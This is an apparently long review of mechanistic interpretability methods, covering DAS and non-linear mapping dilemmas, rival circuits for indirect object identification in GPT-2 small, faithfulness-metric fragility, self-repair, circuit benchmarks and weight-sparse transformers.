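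Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching the whole. They proved that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In GPT-2 small's MLP layer, the rest would have to contribute about −55%. The usual DAS training goal rewards larger effects, so it favours directions with this excess effect. When they changed only the goal, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

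A large effect is therefore not better evidence than a moderate one. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, but the evidence for it comes from the other tests it passed.

### Any algorithm in any network

DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but a network might encode a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers allow any reversible mapping between activations and variables, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task, under a few fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

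Swapping variables between two runs usually creates a combination that neither run contained. An unrestricted mapping can assign each new combination to whichever activation produces the output the algorithm predicts, so in effect the mapping runs the algorithm and the network only produces the answer.

Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce such mappings in practice. Their task was to name the person who receives something, and their algorithm first works out the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Accuracy with a linear mapping came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's task performance during training.

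The flexible mappings failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. A mapping that corresponded to a variable for the order of the names should have worked with any names, so testing on new material can expose some false alignments. The proof guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that it can be learned from examples or will generalise.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the search to linear mappings. This may suit language models because, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes, later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. As of August 2025, the paper reports no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though smaller networks had some. But if researchers assume linearity, they can't discover exceptions to it. Sutter and colleagues call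 this a dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be.

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes mappings that join two unrelated directions. For example, one direction might separate "the man" from "the woman", while another controls whether the model writes "is" or "are". A mapping that joins them makes it appear that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb. Unlike in a dormant pathway, the direction that changes the output is active in normal runs, but it belongs to a different computation.

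They found such false variables with DAS in two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than the usual ones. Some results on addition and grammar in language models rest partly on similar searches. Those results are more convincing when the direction a search finds also works in a setting not used in the search, as when Feucht and colleagues swapped answers between months and plain sums.

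### How much uniqueness matters

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. They think much of the dispute over dormant pathways comes from researchers having different goals. A direction found by DAS can be useful for steering a model even if the model doesn't normally use it.

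The comparison with mechanics fails when rival explanations make different predictions. In the network with two copies of the input, someone who believed the circuit contained only A would expect deleting A to stop the behaviour, but it wouldn't. Explanations that predict the same results for every test so far can still predict different results for the next intervention, which is often the one somebody wants to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that passes the tests. For the two-node network tested only on normal inputs, that would mean reporting that either node is enough.

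Stricter criteria could shorten the list. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a variable is represented, and discusses a stricter definition that gives each variable a separate block of the network. Preferring simple explanations helps less, because in the small networks it didn't narrow the list to one, and it is hard to justify rejecting a quite different explanation for using one more neuron. Another approach is to accept that a network and an algorithm can have several valid mappings between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares circuits through their representations instead.

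Comparisons with untrained networks, which Lepori and colleagues used to check their masks, also catch some false findings. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on BERT's activations classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. This control can't be used to choose between two explanations that both describe something the trained network does, such as the circuits with only A and only B.

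The tiny networks may exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so few swaps can rule out a wrong explanation. A language model that adds numbers up to 999 has about a million possible sums, and an explanation has to work for all of them. However, in the networks where researchers could count the explanations, the number rose steeply with width. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. Researchers have since found rival circuits for a single behaviour in GPT-2 small.

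## Rival circuits for one behaviour in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They have tested claims about circuits on this task more than on any other behaviour, although it involves no arithmetic.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the circuit that later studies examine. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

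### How the circuit finds the other name

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit has 26 attention heads of seven types, and five of these types form the main route:

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | Copies information about the "John" just before it |
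| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and registers its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "went", which also gives away where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final "to" | Fetches this information and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |

They traced this route backwards from the logits with path patching, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for the position where it first occurs. The position signal had the larger effect, so the circuit relies mostly on where the first "John" appears.

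Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty in training when the model is wrong. Backup heads are the seventh type.

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the errors.

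*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) adds evidence from a task about coloured objects. About 78% of the most important heads for this task were the same as those in the circuit for names. When the researchers made inactive parts of the coloured-objects circuit behave more like the circuit for names, accuracy on the coloured-objects task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

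Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with three names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit gap. They left the MLP layers intact, and the role of those layers remains unclear. The model could still perform the task when any one MLP layer except the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together.

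### Heads that take over after ablation

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit gap by only 5%, although it should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads then supplied the name, and Wang and colleagues added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as backups. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the three were removed.

Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The circuit and the full model behaved alike when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the logit gaps differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's gap before any heads were removed. The full model must therefore contain something that the circuit lacks.

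A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit gap, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the simpler circuit, even though removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered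 it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and found self-repair on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the step that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains.

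Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair involves no takeover at all. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of an important signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed) and measured how much a later component helped the right answer:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants for that component. With $c = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.3$, for example, the component contributes −0.1 in a normal run and 0.2 when the signal is absent. Its contribution rises only because it has stopped counteracting the signal, although it looks like a backup that has switched on.

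In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed this formula, all with a negative $\gamma$. In four larger models classifying statements as true or false, 68 of 81 components followed it, though some reinforced the signal instead of opposing it. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the effects at intermediate strengths fairly well. A backup that switches on at some point should instead produce a bend.

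### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure depends heavily on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then tested Wang and colleagues' circuit in several reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%:

- Removing individual edges gave higher scores than removing whole heads.
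- Activations from another prompt gave lower scores than averages.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit specifies.
- Sentences that begin with the repeated name, such as "When John and Mary", gave higher scores than those that begin with the other name.

Testing individual edges at specific positions matches Wang and colleagues' description most closely, and the median score was then well over 100%.

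The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. If the full model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1, averaging the gaps first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

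Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of these extreme scores harmless. The scores tend to occur where the full model has only a weak preference, so the calculation divides by a small number. This doesn't settle which ablation researchers should use.

Miller and colleagues think there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation helps to define the task. Zero ablation deletes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select between names. A circuit that fails one test and passes the other may have been tested on two different tasks.

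The size of a circuit also depends on the test. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that three heads were enough to reach its threshold of 0.9 on this task, while no pair scored above 0.466. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, since they also wanted to include backup heads and heads that work against the answer.

### Circuits that fail on reworded prompts

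Researchers usually find the circuit for a task by averaging over many prompts, which assumes that the model processes them all the same way. Wu and colleagues instead found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks including this one. The circuits differed by sentence template. The split was especially clear for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Since people can express a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers it completely.

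Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another, such as one with a different number of people or a passive sentence. A circuit transferred if it worked as well on the other version as the circuit found there. For the names task in GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions. Only one of the two circuits transferred in six pairs, and neither did in the seventh. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs.

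These failures are often partial, because Rai and colleagues counted any loss of faithfulness larger than the expected noise as a failure. All nine pairs for a task with repeated sequences transferred in both directions, so it is possible to pass the test. Only some rewordings, then, seem to change what the model does.

A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. These are the faithfulness scores:

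| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks like the best explanation of the three, but nearly all its edges come from the two separate circuits. If Wang and colleagues' 15 templates trigger different computations, averaging over them could hide the differences in the same way.

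### Two circuits with 4.1% overlap

These studies changed the measurements or the prompts. Chen and colleagues kept both the same and searched directly for a second circuit. Their method learns a mask, as Csordás and colleagues' did, but over edges instead of weights, and training also rewards a poor performance by the rest of the network. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

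$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Here $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, $p_e$ is the probability that edge $e$ is in the new circuit, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. The penalty grows as the new circuit includes more of the earlier circuit's edges.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with all other edges at zero | 100% | 100% |
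| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that belong to at least one of them, or 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. They found similar pairs for several other tasks, including one about Python documentation, where the overlap was 11%.

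Part of the explanation is mathematical. The model's preference for a name is roughly a sum of contributions from thousands of edges, and accuracy depends only on whether the total favours the right name. There are so many possible subsets of these edges that many will give the same answers. Chen and colleagues proved that such low-overlap circuits exist under mild assumptions.

They also argue that both circuits are active in normal runs, unlike backups that become active only when another component fails. Their own figures make this doubtful. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the network then does no better than guessing. If B were independent, it should still work without A. More likely, the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or the remaining edges outside B interfere with what is left of it.

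Repeated searches with the overlap penalty found 20 circuits that differ in nearly all their edges but have 11 in common. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. A circuit of only the 11 shared edges was correct on more than 90% of prompts.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched these 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time with all other edges set to zero. The chain runs from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10 (known as 10.7), and then to the logits.

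Removing any one of the chain's three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. In a simple chain, removing one edge would lower accuracy as much as removing two, so these edges must also matter in other ways.

Without the three edges, the search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. It still found one for a version in which Chen and colleagues used only one order of names, and they conclude that the model has alternative circuits. But a fixed order makes the task much easier. If every sentence follows the pattern "When Mary and John..., John...", the answer is always the first name, and a circuit can produce it without detecting that "John" occurs twice.

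### Does the model normally use this route?

A search under zero ablation gives a good score to any subgraph that produces the right answer when everything else is set to zero, even if the model never works that way. The three-edge circuit looks like an example, because head 10.7, one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, attends to "Mary" in a normal run and lowers the logit of that name.

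The circuit leaves out the inputs that determine where the head attends. With those inputs at zero, the head attends equally to every position. It then lowers each name's logit once for every time the name occurs, which should reduce "John" twice as much as "Mary" and leave "Mary" ahead. This explanation is an inference from the two papers, and nobody seems to have tested it. If it is right, the circuit gets the correct answer because a head that normally makes that answer less likely instead counts names.

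Other studies give reasons to be cautious about zero ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) points out that a set of heads can score well because zero ablation has removed other heads that interfere. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits need more components to work under zero ablation.

Zero ablation doesn't explain all the variety, however. Chen and colleagues also used two older search methods, one of which removes edges one at a time and one of which learns a mask. They varied the order in which the former tested heads, and the random starting point of the latter:

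| Search | Other edges | Average size | Edges found in every run | Edges found in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge at a time | Set to zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| One edge at a time | Taken from another prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Learned mask, right name only | Taken from another prompt | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Learned mask, model's full output | Taken from another prompt | 499 | 226 | 787 |

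Replacing ablated activations with those from another prompt instead of zeros raised the share of edges common to all runs from 4% to 29%, so zero ablation accounts for much of the disagreement. The lowest overlap between two runs also depended on the goal of the search. It was 6%, even without zero ablation, when the mask only had to favour the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

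The objection is therefore convincing for the three-edge circuit and partly convincing for the low-overlap pairs. Running the search on an untrained network, as Lepori and colleagues did for their masks, would show how much of a circuit can come from the search alone.

### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much such choices would matter to someone relying on the result. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit could supply part of that description. The circuit would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, reached a different conclusion.

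Mahale varied seven choices, including the search goal, the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published work, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. The software crashed on one of the seven search goals, which left 15,840 of the 18,480 planned combinations. No circuit met the required threshold in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 were usable.

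A fixed program turned each circuit into a short conclusion about which layers it mainly uses (early, middle or late) and how many components it involves. The conclusions differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common conclusion, found in 41.1% of the usable settings, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, found in 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

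These two conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' circuit runs through many layers, so a search that keeps only the last steps will point to late layers, while one that keeps every step can point to early ones. Circuit size ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges across settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the share of differing pairs fell to 27.5%. It was still 27.1% when the conclusion named only the layers.

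Random circuits of the same sizes led to different conclusions in 42.3% of pairs, more often than the discovered circuits did, so the searches do find something real about the model. But the discovered circuits agreed more often than random ones only at sizes up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges they agreed less often, though that comparison isn't very informative, because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and so almost always gets the same label.

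The usable circuits also vary in quality. Almost every circuit passed under one measure of success, which accounted for 52% of the usable circuits. About a third of the usable circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest chose the right name about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many researchers would reject such circuits as explanations before comparing them, so the 73.2% disagreement rate probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. Agreeing on a measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but the conclusions still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

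Mahale's study covers one model and one task. A smaller replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run when the paper came out in August 2026.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five Pythia models that had to continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D ... A B C". They searched for circuits using either common or rare tokens and found 75 with clearly different edges. But circuits found on common tokens also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance.

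Makou and colleagues also swapped internal values between prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones, and the models could use either set of values. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules with separate sets of components, and the tests distinguished the two sets.

The evidence is mixed on whether the rival circuits for names in GPT-2 small share one mechanism. The 11 edges common to Chen and colleagues' circuits resemble Makou and colleagues' shared core, so many of those circuits may be the same short path with different edges around it. But when Rai and colleagues reworded the task, circuits found on one version often lost faithfulness on another, which is evidence against a shared mechanism.

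Mahale rejects the idea that the circuits are interchangeable, because they made mistakes on different prompts. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from their accuracies alone. This shows little about the smallest circuits, since circuits that merely guess would also score about 0. Agreement stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, where accuracy reached 95%. That is better evidence of a difference, but the few remaining mistakes could come from prompts on which a slight disturbance changes the answer. A more direct test would be to swap internal values between circuits that all do the task well, as Makou and colleagues did between kinds of prompt.

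## Networks whose circuits are known or made easy to read

When two searches find different circuits in GPT-2 small, researchers have no known correct circuit to compare them with. Some researchers therefore build networks whose circuits they know in advance and test the search methods on those. Others train networks to have simpler circuits, or try to prove that a circuit matches the full network.

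### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

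One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its first instruction marks each token with a 1 if it is an "x" and a 0 otherwise, and its second averages the marks up to the current position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler first draws the program as a graph and works out which values each step can take. It then turns each step into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-made designs. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every step comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the weights. In this example the stream holds 14 numbers, 12 for the input and one each for the mark and the fraction.

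Lindner and colleagues also compiled transformers from programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance. Because the circuits in these transformers are known, a search method that misses part of one has clearly made a mistake. But most weights in a compiled transformer are zero and no two variables share a direction, so a method could succeed there and fail on a trained network. Compiling a program shows that a transformer can carry out the algorithm, but not whether a transformer would learn it in training.

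### Training a network around a known circuit

To get more natural test cases, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow circuits they had chosen. Eighty-five of the circuits came from compiled programs, and one was a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for names.

Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a known circuit to an attention head or MLP layer in the new network. During training, they swapped the value of a step between two inputs in the known circuit, made the same swap in the assigned component and penalised any difference between the two outputs. The method thus trains the network for interchange intervention accuracy, which is otherwise used as a test.

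A network could meet this goal by responding correctly to every swap in its assigned components, even if other components also changed its answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped an unassigned component. All the networks they evaluated scored 100% on both tests with new inputs.

In the one network compared in detail, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network. The circuits may not be perfectly clean, though, because setting unassigned components to zero affects the output. The second penalty allows a component to contribute the same amount on every input, and setting the component to zero removes that constant contribution.

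On 16 of these networks, the most accurate search method was ACDC, which tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter. Edge attribution patching did about as well when the slope was averaged over several steps, but the plain version did poorly. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a language model, but success is weaker evidence because each network is tiny and has only one task.

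### Scoring the search methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that compares search methods mostly on ordinary language models. The tasks are the one about Mary and John, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranks the model's edges by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits from the top 0.1% of edges, the top 0.2% and so on up to all of them, and measures how far their faithfulness $f$ is from 1:

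$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, and CMD stands for circuit-model distance. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would score 0.1, and a perfect method would score 0. A second score rewards circuits for good performance, even if they outperform the full model.

Mueller and colleagues also ran the methods on a network trained around a known circuit for names. There, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5 and higher is better. In the other columns, lower is better:

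| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run | not run |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same, slope averaged between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
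| The same, slope averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Averaging the slope between two inputs, as Hanna and colleagues do, gave the best results overall. The near-perfect scores on arithmetic are less impressive than they look, because the formula weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the score. A method whose circuits failed completely below that size and worked perfectly above it would still score about 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

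The first two columns also suggest that a method can find faithful circuits without finding the right one, though the columns come from different networks. Patching every edge separately was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing edges one at a time misses their joint effects.

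Two circuits with almost no edges in common, like those Chen and colleagues found, can score equally well on size and faithfulness. This is a more basic objection to ranking methods by those scores, because treating the best score as a sign that a method has found the model's circuit assumes that there is only one. That assumption is reasonable for a network that researchers trained around a chosen circuit, but in an ordinary network a good score shows only that the method finds subgraphs that reproduce the behaviour.

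A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable, such as the carry in two-digit addition. If a method has located the carry, replacing its value in 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method, distributed alignment search, succeeded in 65% of swaps. In Gemma 2 2B, the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues think these models may have no carry variable. That would fit how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, by combining a rough estimate with the last digit.

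They also suggest that the carry might have a non-linear representation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods located variables substantially better in a later competition on the benchmark. Sutter and colleagues' proof is a reason for caution about this result, because a flexible enough mapping can make almost any variable appear to be present. In the circuit part of the competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well.

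### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to make the network simpler. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Their sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

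To find circuits, the researchers created 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they learned a mask that keeps as few parts of the model as possible while reaching a set level of performance. They fixed the other parts at their average values over the general training text rather than over the task's prompts, which also removes information that all the prompts share. When a sparse model and a dense one, whose weights aren't constrained to be sparse, performed equally well on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

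### A circuit that measures bracket depth

One of the tasks is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat or "]]" if the model is inside a list within a list. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four edges, and works in three steps:

1. The embedding of each "[" activates an opening-bracket detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens so far, so its output is the detector's average. This average stands for the depth.
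3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. Below it, the head attends to a "sink", which adds nothing. Above it, the head attends to the tokens and raises the logit of "]]".

Because the circuit takes an average instead of counting, Gao and colleagues predicted two failures. An unmatched "[" before a flat list should raise the average and make the list look nested. Many extra tokens in a nested list should lower the average and make it look flat. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

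| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |

The model failed in both of the ways predicted from the circuit. A comment with an extra bracket made it wrongly close a flat list with "]]", and long nested lists made the unpruned model wrongly answer "]". This is strong evidence for the circuit because the predictions were about inputs unlike those used to find it. Ito and colleagues' network, which keeps a running count of brackets, doesn't have this trouble with long inputs.

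Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This hints that they share a circuit with sparse models and also use an average, but they could fail for another reason.

The diagram is also simpler than the network. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted. In this one, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without prompts designed for the task.

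### What sparsity costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense one, partly because AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and the non-zero weights are scattered. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the leading ones.

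OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways forward, which are more efficient training and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. This shows that the dense model has a usable representation of the same information, but not that the two models compute it in the same way, because training had pushed them to match. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits a dense model's own weights into sparse parts.

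### Doubts about the pruned circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. Drori then pruned a model for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right, while choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model doesn't do.

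In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits nearly always failed. Some nodes also had a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

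Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori grants that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would take about 100 nodes for the choice between "he" and "she". The results are a problem for pruning, not for sparse training itself. They are also a good reason not to judge methods only by circuit size and task performance.

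Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. They accepted it only if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered little.

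By the strictest measure used, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, though most of the remaining weights still have no short description.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A circuit might also reproduce a behaviour by luck. A simple statistical test is to draw many random circuits of the same size and count how many are at least as faithful as the one a search found. If only one in 1,000 is, luck is an unlikely explanation. Mueller and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shi and colleagues that tests whether the idea of a circuit makes sense for a network at all.

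Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, compared their circuits with random ones of up to 60% of the model's size. Larger random circuits make the comparison harder because they are more likely to contain the important parts. The researchers report that their circuits were 80% more faithful than the random ones.

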